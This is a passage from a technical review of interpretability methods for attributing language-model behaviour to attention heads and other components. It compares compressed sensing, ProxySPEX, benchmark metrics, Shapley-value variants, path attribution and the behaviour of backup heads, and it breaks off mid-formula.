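To check for missed components, a researcher can patch random subsets of the low-ranked ones and calculate an upper limit on the largest remaining effect. But all these tests compared the estimates with the effect of patching each component alone, so even a perfect estimate would give substitutes such as P and B a score of zero. Kramár and colleagues also tested only the order of the estimates, not their size. They are less confident about patching whole layers, where the changes are larger and the straight-line assumption is weaker.

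### Ablating random sets of heads

Gradients are unavailable when the result is a model's accuracy at writing code or solving problems, because accuracy does not change smoothly. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, instead ablate random sets of heads and infer each head's effect from the pattern of results. Their model is

accuracy in run i = β₀ + sum of xⱼ over the heads j ablated in run i + error,

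where xⱼ is the change in accuracy from ablating head j. With more heads than runs, many sets of values would fit the data equally well. The researchers use the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of xⱼ and so sets most of them to zero. Any interaction between heads goes into the error term.

According to compressed sensing theory, if only k of N effects are large and the effects are additive, a number of runs proportional to k log(N/k) is enough to find them. Bair and colleagues treat this result as a guide, since heads do not satisfy the conditions exactly. Their preferred version also balances the random sets so that every head is ablated about equally often.

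The experiments covered six Llama and Qwen models. Setting the five selected heads to zero lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 40.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 60.5 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by about 1 point in each model. Removing five random heads from the Llama model lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points.

Two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, accounted for most of the damage in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier researchers had found that one attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second, so the method found heads already known to play a role in arithmetic. The model performed poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the selected heads and ablated most of the others, so the selected heads are not a complete circuit. Bair and colleagues also excluded "universal" heads, whose removal harms many tasks, which partly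 explains why scores on general benchmarks fell so little.

The obvious alternative is a greedy search, which ablates each remaining head in turn, removes the one whose ablation lowers performance most, and repeats until five are gone. The table shows how far Llama-3.1-8B's performance fell, in percentage points, when each method's five heads were ablated. The numbers in brackets are counts of model evaluations.

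| Task | Greedy search | One pass over all heads | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.4 (5,120) | 47.9 (1,024) | 48.4 (100) |
| Writing code | 20.0 (5,120) | 17.0 (1,024) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.9 (1,024) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 (5,120) | 43.4 (1,024) | 34.5 (100) |

Compressed sensing used up to about 50 times fewer evaluations than greedy search, but greedy search did more damage on every task, possibly because it retests the remaining heads after each removal and can find a backup. The evaluation counts leave out tuning. Bair and colleagues tried several settings for each task to choose the number of random sets and the share of heads to ablate. Running the nine settings they recommend as a starting point separately would take 1,800 evaluations, more than a single pass over all the heads requires.

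The share of heads ablated determines which interactions the method can detect. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 100 runs ablated about 20 of the 1,024 heads (2%), so each head was ablated in only about two runs. If each of the other heads in the three-head example is intact 98% of the time, P's expected contribution is only 0.08, while F's is almost 4. Like single ablation, the method measures heads in a nearly intact network and gives backups almost no credit.

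### Fitting a model that includes interactions

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also starts from randomly masked runs, but fits a model that can represent interactions. The model uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. If a tree splits on whether head A is intact, and splits on head B only when A is intact, then B's effect on the prediction depends on A.

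ProxySPEX then converts the trees into a sum of terms, one for each set of components, and keeps the largest terms. Each term has a Fourier coefficient, and a researcher can calculate Möbius terms or Shapley values from these coefficients. An optimisation program also uses the Fourier coefficients to find the subset of components of a given size with the highest predicted performance.

The trees learn efficiently when a strong interaction among several components is accompanied by strong terms for smaller sets of those components. Butler and colleagues checked for this pattern in words and image patches. For the strongest terms, more than 80% of the sets formed by leaving out one member were also among the strongest. They did not report this check for attention heads. The trees performed worse in simulations without this pattern, such as a function built only from interactions among five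 inputs.

The three-head example shows what a purely additive model misses. Across the eight coalitions, the best additive fit is −1, plus 3 if F is intact, 1 if P is intact and 1 if B is intact. This fit explains 73% of the variance and correctly ranks F first. However, it predicts that removing P and B together lowers the output by 2, when the actual drop is 4.

Butler and colleagues tested whether this matters for pruning attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 231 American history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and used 120 to choose which heads to keep and the other 111 to test the pruned models. For each of three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), with 96 heads per group, they measured accuracy on the 120 questions under 5,000 random masks. They then used ProxySPEX and the lasso to choose heads at three levels of pruning.

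ProxySPEX kept accuracy higher than the lasso did in every group at every level. It also beat the best of 5,000 random selections. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't tabulate them. With 111 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the consistent direction of the differences is more informative than any single gap. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the fitted model in deeper layers, especially those between heads in the same layer.

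Bair and colleagues compared their method directly with ProxySPEX by using each to select five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Evaluations | Heads searched | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Compressed sensing | 300 | 1,024 | 41.1 | 61.2 |
| Compressed sensing | 100 | 1,024 | 34.1 | 46.1 |

The additive method matched ProxySPEX with fewer evaluations and a much larger search space. But ProxySPEX had only 500 evaluations, a tenth of what Butler and colleagues had used. It was also helped by a search limited to layers 14 to 16, which contain the two heads that account for most of the damage. The results also vary between runs. In another test by Bair and colleagues, compressed sensing with 300 evaluations lowered the GSM8K score by an average of 52.4 points, so a gap of 0.8 means little.

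The two papers' conclusions can be reconciled because the papers asked different questions. Butler and colleagues asked which heads the model could lose together, and sampled masks uniformly, which leaves about half of the 96 heads ablated. Substitution between heads matters a great deal in that setting. Bair and colleagues asked which five heads do the most damage when ablated with almost everything else intact, and on mathematics two heads dominated. An additive model can be good enough for finding those five heads but a poor guide to heavy pruning.

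### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Comparisons like these depend on the task each team chooses. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to test methods on the same models, prompts and corrupted inputs. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. A method ranks the components or edges, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, while replacing the rest with their values on the corrupted input. It scores each circuit C by

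faithfulness = [v(C) − v(no components)] / [v(all components) − v(no components)],

where v is the logit difference.

The benchmark summarises the results with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. Circuits that strongly favour the right answer do well on CPR, while those that behave like the full model do well on CMD.

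Faithfulness exceeds 1 when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Suppose we add a fourth head to the three-head network, and it lowers the full network's logit difference by 1, to 3. A circuit of F and P scores 4, so its faithfulness is 4/3. Leaving out the harmful head improves the circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an open competition on the benchmark. The table shows results for IOI, and the CMD of exact patching comes from Mueller and colleagues.

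| Method for scoring edges | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact activation patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Scores for whole routes | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

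The CPR and CMD columns must come from different circuits, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.30 are on average at least 1.30 away from 1. Ranking edges by how much they help produces circuits that suit CPR, while ranking them by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts, produces circuits that suit CMD.

Exact patching sometimes did worse than its own approximation. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known IOI circuit and measured how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time, worse than a random ranking, while the gradient methods for edges did so 71% to 81% of the time. Exact patching was run on fewer examples because it is so slow, but Mueller and colleagues also point out that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. The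 route-based method did very well on GPT-2 small and badly on Qwen-2.5, so following whole routes does not reliably solve the problem.

Gradient methods are still improving. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which modifies the backward pass, had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two.

### Learning the order directly

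Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the ranking itself. The name refers to nested Russian dolls, because each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a pair of prompts and a random circuit size k.
2. Convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Each mask value is a sigmoid of the component's score plus a constant, which is the same for all components.
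3. Run the clean prompt, mixing each component's output with its value from the corrupted prompt. A mask value of 1 leaves the component intact, and 0 replaces it completely.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the masked network favours the right answer more strongly.

The mask values must add up to k, so raising one component's value means lowering others. A component's score rises if restoring it helps more than restoring a typical component near the cutoff. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of ordinary gradient descent gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps measure gradients in networks already masked using the current scores, so a component's score can depend on which others are present.

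An order trained this way can do better than any method that scores identical components equally. Suppose the three-head network also has the minor head M from earlier, which always adds 0.5. The table shows the logit difference as each ranking adds heads to the circuit.

| Ranking | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation: F, M, P, B | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
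| Shapley value: F, P, B, M | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Best order over all sizes: F, P, M, B | 0 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Once P is in the circuit, B adds nothing, so M should come next. The Shapley value must give P and B the same score, so it cannot place M between them. The best order gives a better three-head circuit, but that order alone does not show that B could replace P.

On the benchmark's secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 45.9% to 343%. On the public test set, it also beat eight other methods that Arora and colleagues had tuned themselves, including exact patching, integrated gradients and two other ways of learning masks. On arithmetic, it gave high ranks to heads 15.13 and 16.21 of Llama-3.1-8B, which also dominated the results of Bair and colleagues.

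The CPR score of 5.6 is strong evidence that the method can separate components that support the right answer from those that oppose it, but it is not evidence that the circuits reproduce the model. Their average faithfulness is so far above 1 that they would have a CMD of at least about 4.6, which is worse than the roughly 0.7 for random circuits. The method also trains on the logit difference that CPR measures, although the test prompts are new.

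Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide poor results at others, and half of the score comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the components. They therefore introduced compactness, which measures how often a circuit still ranks the right answer above the alternative, with more weight on small circuits. On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component. Sampling small circuits more often during training put it ahead but lowered its CPR.

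None of these comparisons includes Shapley values for components, which are absent from the results tables of Mueller and colleagues and Arad and colleagues, and from the methods that Arora and colleagues tested. Butler and colleagues cite a related result for input features, in which SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, predicted a model's output on masked text less accurately than guessing the average output. The lasso did much better. Exact Shapley values can do better than SHAP did there. In the three-head example, they explain 64% of the variance across coalitions, compared with 73% for the best additive fit. The closest test for components is still Ghorbani and Zou's, in which Shapley values beat a gradient method at finding the important filters of an image classifier.

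## How to credit components that feed one another

The Shapley value treats components as players who can join a coalition in any order, but in a network, many components compute their outputs from the outputs of others. Suppose F feeds P, P writes the answer, and the output is 1 if both are intact and 0 otherwise. Ablating either one lowers the output by 1, so single ablation gives each a score of 1. The Shapley value gives each a score of 1/2, because each completes the pair in one of the two possible orders. Path patching attributes the full effect of 1 to a single path, from F through P to the output.

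A supporter of path patching could object that P only passes on what it received from F, so the credit shouldn't be split in half between them. A supporter of Shapley values could reply that giving each component a score of 1 makes the total twice the output. They disagree about whether to divide credit among the components in a chain or give each one full credit.

This problem does not arise among components in the same layer, because they cannot feed one another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved a version of this for attention flow, a method that treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the greatest possible flow through them. If all the players are in one layer, each player's outflow is its Shapley value in a game whose payoff is the total flow. If they are in different layers, adding up their outflows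 counts the same flow more than once. Because the payoff is flow rather than the model's answer, we can infer little from the proof about how much a component affects the answer.

### Allowing only some orders

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed giving the orders unequal weights w, which add up to 1:

asymmetric value of i = sum over all orders of w(order) × [v(players before i, with i) − v(players before i)].

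Asymmetric Shapley values keep every Shapley axiom except symmetry. The method was designed for input features where some affect others, as a person's age affects their education. The distal version uses only orders that add causes before their effects, and the proximate version uses only orders that add effects before their causes.

In the chain, either restriction on the order gives all the credit to one end. If F must be restored before P, F adds nothing and P adds 1. If P must be restored first, F adds 1. The same happens in the three-head example, where F feeds both P and B.

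| Allowed orders | F | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 8/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| F before P and B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| P and B before F | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is identical to single ablation.

With input features, the distal version gives more credit to the other end of the chain. Frye and colleagues fill in a missing feature with values that are likely given the known ones. If one feature completely determines another, knowing the cause gives the same information as knowing both, so the cause gets all the credit. But an ablated P blocks the signal from F, so applying the "causes first" rule to ablated components credits the effects instead.

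Frye and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that equal treatment can hide known causal relationships. When two features carry the same information, symmetry forces them to share the credit even if one is known to produce the other. They also argue that each direction of ordering helps answer a useful question. In one test, they generated artificial college admissions data in which men and women tended to apply to different departments. They put department before gender, so gender's score measured what gender added once department was known. That score was zero when gender affected admission only through choice of department, but nonzero when men also received more unreported referrals. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases.

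If one group of features always comes first, its asymmetric values add up to the accuracy the model gains from that group alone. Frye and colleagues tested this on brain recordings with 178 time steps by training a separate model on each initial stretch. The accuracy of these models closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values.

This argument supports reporting an asymmetric value together with the question it answers, but it gives little support to the claim that F contributes nothing to the chain. Restoring components from the first layer upwards measures what each adds while everything after it is ablated, and researchers rarely mean that when they ask which components produced an output.

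Frye and colleagues warn that mistaken causal information would cancel the method's benefits, but a network's computation graph is known exactly. The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) also lets users specify a partial order by ordering groups of features and treating the features within each group equally. The heads in one layer could form such a group. Researchers must still choose the direction of the ordering, because the graph does not determine it.

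Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that a feature can never get credit for cooperating with its effects if it always precedes them. Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats the edges of the causal graph as the players and scores each feature by the sum of its outgoing edges. In their example, the output is the larger of two features, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. Half of X₂'s value comes from X₁ and the other half arises independently. With features as players, X₁ gets 3/4 and X₂ gets 5/4, because setting X₂ to 2 produces the whole output, including the part X₂ inherited from X₁. With edges as players, X₁ gets 3/2 and X₂ gets 1/2, the amount by which X₂'s independent part exceeds that part's average.

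DAG-SHAP is less useful for components, because a component's inputs completely determine its output, leaving it no independent part. In the chain, sending the clean signal from F to P is enough to restore the answer, so F would get the full credit of 1 and P would get nothing. Tracing back one step further would give all the credit to the input tokens.

### Crediting the edges

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, also assign credit to edges, but let it pass through each node undiminished. The calculation works as follows:

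1. Set every node to its value on a background input.
2. Choose a random order for the edges leaving each node.
3. Starting from the source, follow the edges depth-first in that order, updating each node as the new value reaches it.
4. Whenever a route reaches the output, credit the resulting change to every edge on that route.
5. Repeat for all the possible orders and average the results.

The credit entering a node equals the credit leaving it, and the credits on the edges across any cut between source and output add up to the total change. In the chain, the edge into F, the edge from F to P and the edge from P to the output each get a credit of 1. These credits are a single contribution measured at three points, which is also how path patching describes the chain.

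Sun and colleagues criticise Shapley Flow because the features' scores can add up to more than the change in output. The scores can exceed it, but this misleads only researchers who add scores from different depths. Sun and colleagues also object that the method assigns no independent contribution to a feature that has causes in the graph. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg dealt with this in their experiments by giving every feature its own noise source, which components don't need.

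Shapley Flow therefore carries over to components more easily than the other two methods. When an edge is removed, the receiving node keeps using the sender's background value, as it does in path patching, where that value comes from a corrupted input. However, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg measured the method's accuracy only on linear models, where it recovered direct and indirect effects without error. Linear models have no interactions, so this does not test how the method divides a joint effect. They justify that division with a proof that no other rule satisfies their versions of the Shapley axioms at every cut.

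### Routes or components as players

The two-layer network from the discussion of path patching shows how much credit depends on the choice of players. Its output is 12 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The first set of players is the network's four routes.

| Route | Drop when corrupted alone | Gain when restored alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| input, f0, f1 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
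| input, skip, f1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| input, f0, output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| input, skip, output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 12 |

The two routes into f1 share a cross term of 4. Corrupting one route at a time counts this term twice, and restoring one at a time leaves it out. The Shapley value splits it equally between the two routes. Shapley Flow produces the same four numbers.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found the same pattern in a network that computes a + b − ab. If a and b are both 1, the output is 1. Patching one route at a time gives effects that add up to 0, and keeping only one route at a time gives effects that add up to 2. The Shapley values are 1 for each direct route and −½ for each route through the product, which add up to the correct total of 1.

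Their own measure, path contribution, multiplies the gradients along a route and accumulates the product as the input moves from its baseline to its actual value. It equals the Shapley value whenever the output is linear in each route's copy of the input with the other copies held fixed. Otherwise the two may differ, but the path contributions still add up to the change in output.

Liu and colleagues used path contributions to explain why a neuron in a network that recognises handwritten digits was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The neuron had 16,384 routes to that score, and their large positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. A single score for the neuron would also be near zero if all its routes were weak. They checked the path contributions by patching all the positive routes together, then all the negative ones, for every combination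 of digit and output score. The effects were close to the sums of the path contributions. This is useful evidence because the method guarantees a correct sum only for the complete set of routes.

Now let the players be f0 and f1 themselves, with zero as the replacement value.

| Intact components | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| f0 | 3 |
| f1 | 2 |
| both | 12 |

Restoring f0 adds 2 if f1 is ablated and 10 if f1 is intact, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. Restoring f1 adds 1 if f0 is ablated and 9 if f0 is intact, so its Shapley value is 5. Together they account for 11 of the 12, and the remaining 1 comes from the direct route, which passes through neither.

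The routes through f0, however, add up to 8, and those through f1 add up to 9. Both totals include the most important route, worth 6, because it passes through both components. Splitting its value equally removes the double counting but gives 5 to f0 and 6 to f1, which reverses the ranking obtained when the components are the players.

The cross term causes the reversal. It disappears if either component is ablated, so when the components are the players, each gets 2 of the term's 4 units. When the routes are the players, the route through both components gets 2 units and the route that skips f0 gets the other 2. Splitting the shared route's units equally between the components leaves f1 with 3 of the 4 units and f0 with 1.

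Both rankings are valid. Component values are averages that include cases where the other component is disabled. Route values are computed with every component working, and only the information that reaches each one varies. Component values are therefore more useful for deciding which components to remove, and route values for tracing how the network processes a prompt. A statement such as "f0 is responsible for half of the output" is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the players are components or routes.

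### Sharing credit among a head's inputs

Some methods divide credit only among components that work in parallel, and pass it backwards everywhere else. *Circuit Fingerprints* uses Shapley values to divide credit among an attention head's query, key and value channels. These channels do not feed one another within the head, so the method does not have to account for their order.

The method was tested on IOI, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions, using GPT-2 small and three other models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Its circuits had a circuit-model distance of 0.01 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match to the model. These distances were close to those of plain attribution patching, but 0.01 to 0.08 worse than those of attribution patching with integrated gradients in all 11 combinations of model and task. The results are for the whole method, so we can't tell from them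 whether Shapley shares work better than giving each channel a third.

The shares partly agree with the known IOI circuit. Name movers depended mostly on their queries, where path patching had also found the signal from the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads depended mostly on their keys, whereas path patching had traced the repeated-name signal into their values. The Shapley method's simplifications may explain this difference. It considers only the last position in the prompt, ignores layer normalisation, and scores a coalition by how well the head's output aligns with the direction separating the two answers, rather than by the effect on the model's output.

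### Naming routes without interventions

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces Unpack, a method that lists complete routes from a single run of the model. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit and works backwards to the input tokens. At an attention head, it divides the credit among the positions the head attended to, and then among the earlier components that supplied the head's query, key and value. At an MLP layer, it divides the credit among neurons, and then among the components that activated them. One route Unpack found for S-inhibition head 8.6 runs from the second mention of the repeated name, through the first MLP layer, into the head's values.

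Unpack gives the query, key and value a third of the credit each, without averaging over coalitions. Chen, van Stein and Plaat used 100 prompts to check it against the known connections in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. For each connection, they started from the receiving heads and ranked earlier heads by the credit each earlier head got through the expected channel.

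| Known connection | Expected heads found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 95% | 1 |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 96% | 2 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads' keys | 98% | 3 |

This is a strong match for a method that changes nothing in the network, but the researchers knew which channel to examine. They acknowledge that without this knowledge, MLP layers and early heads can rank highly only because many routes pass through them.

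Unpack also gave the correct name more credit than any other token on 97% of the prompts. That figure is less impressive because it was the highest of six versions of the method that Chen, van Stein and Plaat compared on the same prompts, with the lowest at 1%. The correct name would also receive credit anyway because the model copies it. A better test measured how much each mention of the repeated name supported predicting that name. The first mention scored 22.2 and the second only 7.3. In prompts without a repeated name, the name at the second position scored 23.9 for predicting itself. The drop from 23.9 to 7.3 is what one would expect if the second mention triggers the suppression of the repeated name. The first mention also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

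Unpack describes a single run, so its scores do not predict what would happen if a route were cut. In the chain, it would credit the route through F and P, as path patching does, but a researcher would still need to corrupt that route to find out whether another could replace it.

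## Whether backup components deserve credit

The path that produced an answer may have a backup that would have produced it if the first path had not. The name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, have backups. Whether a backup is part of the reason for the model's answer depends on the purpose of the explanation.

A backup component that wrote nothing on a prompt naturally gets no credit when the purpose is to explain the model's output on that prompt, because it contributed nothing to it. It should get credit if the purpose is to predict which behaviours survive an edit, because a developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know which components would restore it, including those that are idle now.

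Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, give an example of why edits fail. They identified a few directions in the residual stream of a Gemma-2 model for each of three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Adding eight of these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for one kind, 86% for another and 40% for the third. Yet removing such directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. The directions weren't necessary for the behaviour, even though adding them produced most of it in two cases. A developer would face the same problem with backup heads, although those are separate components rather than directions.

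Philosophers have a similar puzzle. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) discusses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw seems to be the cause, even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. One way to justify this is to ask whether the bottle would have broken without her throw if we ignored Billy's. The paper points out that we then have to say what ignoring the backup means, and why we should care about a situation in which it is missing. The first question has an exact answer in a neural network, where ignoring a backup means freezing its output at the value it had in the clean run.

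### Saturating and dormant backups

In the three-head example, F feeds both P and B, and either P or B can write the answer. Two mechanisms fit the values in this example. Let F, P and B equal 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, and let p and b be the amounts that P and B write.

In the saturating mechanism, both heads write the answer and a later layer caps the total:

p = F × P, b = F × B, output = 4 × min(1, p + b).

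In the dormant mechanism, P's output keeps B silent:

p = F × P, b = F × B × (1 − p), output = 4 × (p + b).

| Measurement | Saturating | Dormant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount B writes in the intact network | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of ablating P | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values of P and B | 2/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 and 2/3 |
| Cost of cutting P's direct route to the output, with B held fixed | 0 | 4 |
| Cost of cutting B's direct route, with P held fixed | 0 | 0 |
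| Cost of cutting both direct routes | 4 | 4 |

Path patching can distinguish the two mechanisms, but Shapley values cannot, because they depend only on the coalition values. Philosophers call the saturating case overdetermination and the dormant case preemption, although Dyrkolbotn (2017) notes in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the exact meaning of both terms tends to be elusive.

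Path patching can also miss a head's contribution. In the saturating network, cutting either route alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests one route at a time would conclude that neither head matters. Cutting both reveals the overlap. Treating the two direct routes as the players gives Shapley values of 2 and 2 in the saturating network, and 4 and 0 in the dormant one. Shapley averaging can therefore either credit a backup or give it no credit, depending on whether removing a head changes what the other heads write.

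If B is dormant, its value of 2/3 as a component is not directly useful for either purpose. B contributed 0 to this output, and ablating it after P would reduce the output by 4. An average of 2/3 would suit someone who expected components to fail at random, but a developer planning a particular edit needs to know about the reduction of 4.

### From the name movers to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backups in 2022, suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without those parts.

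Backups affect the evaluation of a circuit. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's average logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. But ablating whole groups of heads, such as the name movers, reduced the smaller circuit's performance much more than the model's, so the smaller circuit was misleading about the effects of edits. Adding the backups did not fully solve this problem. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the 26-head circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference.

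McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that backup behavior can arise without dropout. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, on prompts that required factual answers, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured how much every other layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred answer.

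In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's score, now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the first response after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though the compensation was only partial on average.

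For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than removing only its direct contribution, even though ablation also disrupts later layers that use its output. A total effect smaller than the direct effect is a sign of repair. The two measures were poorly correlated in all but the late layers.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, attributes part of the repair to layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Ablating a head that writes a large vector can shrink the stream, so the division scales up whatever remains, including other support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda also found late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

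Two later experiments suggest that normalisation explains only a small part of the backup effect, at least for the components they examined. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation factors at their intact values, the IOI backups still showed about 81% of the growth in importance that normally follows the loss of the name movers. On a different task, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

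### A switch or a counterweight

An experiment that only compares intact and ablated components cannot show whether a backup switches on abruptly or responds gradually. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

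The researchers set these core neurons to a range of values. A setting λ = 1 means the neuron's value on the original statement, λ = −1 its value on the paired statement, and λ = 0 the midpoint. They then measured how much later parts of the model, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. A component that switched on would contribute a constant amount until the signal was weak enough, and then more. Most of the contributions instead followed a straight line:

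contribution = own + γλ.

A negative γ means that the contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the results at ½ and −½, depending on the model. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers chose directions that write words related to truth or falsity. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

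Gong and colleagues found independent evidence that the backups respond gradually. When they scaled down the name movers' outputs a quarter at a time, the backups' outputs grew to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times their original size. These increases are nearly equal, as the straight-line account predicts.

This complicates the question of credit, because a counterweight may already be affecting the intact output. Suppose that in the three-head network P writes 6, and B writes −2 while P is intact and 4 once P is ablated. The output is 4 with or without P, as before, but ablating B alone now raises it to 6. B is therefore harmful on this prompt while P is intact, but becomes essential once P is ablated. Its Shapley value is 0, because the two orders in which it lowers the output by 2 cancel the one order in which it raises the output by 4. A researcher who saw only that value would conclude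 that B is irrelevant.

GPT-2 small contains a rough version of this. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that ablating it after the name movers have been removed lowers the logit difference by 0.27.

It is less clear what triggers the backups' response. In the dormant mechanism above, P suppresses B through a direct connection. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of why compression does more harm to larger language models, tested such a connection for retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from earlier in the text. After full ablation of these heads, the selected backup heads contributed more on average. When the retrieval heads' output was removed only from the direct inputs of selected later heads, the backups' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. The trigger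 must therefore depend on more than this direct connection, perhaps on other components that the retrieval heads influence. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of tokens that the model is already predicting, did contribute more after the direct cut. A map of direct connections could therefore explain the copy-suppression heads' response but miss the backup heads' response.

### Conditional Co-Ablation

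Conditional Co-Ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues designed to find backups, gives a score to each head outside a chosen primary set, such as the three name movers:

score of head u = effect of ablating u with the primary set ablated − effect of ablating u with it intact.

The effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the clean run, so computing it doesn't require the right answer. Subtracting the second term removes heads that are important in both conditions.

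The comparison is necessary because the name movers and their backups interact. Ablating the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28 and ablating the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, but ablating all eleven lowers it by 1.30. If each group is treated as one component, their interaction is about −0.72.

Gong and colleagues also proved that some backups are undetectable from a common kind of measurement. Let q be 1 when the primary set is intact and 0 when it is ablated. A backup b has activation a, which is 1 unless someone ablates it, and the strength of the answer is

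q + (1 − q)a.

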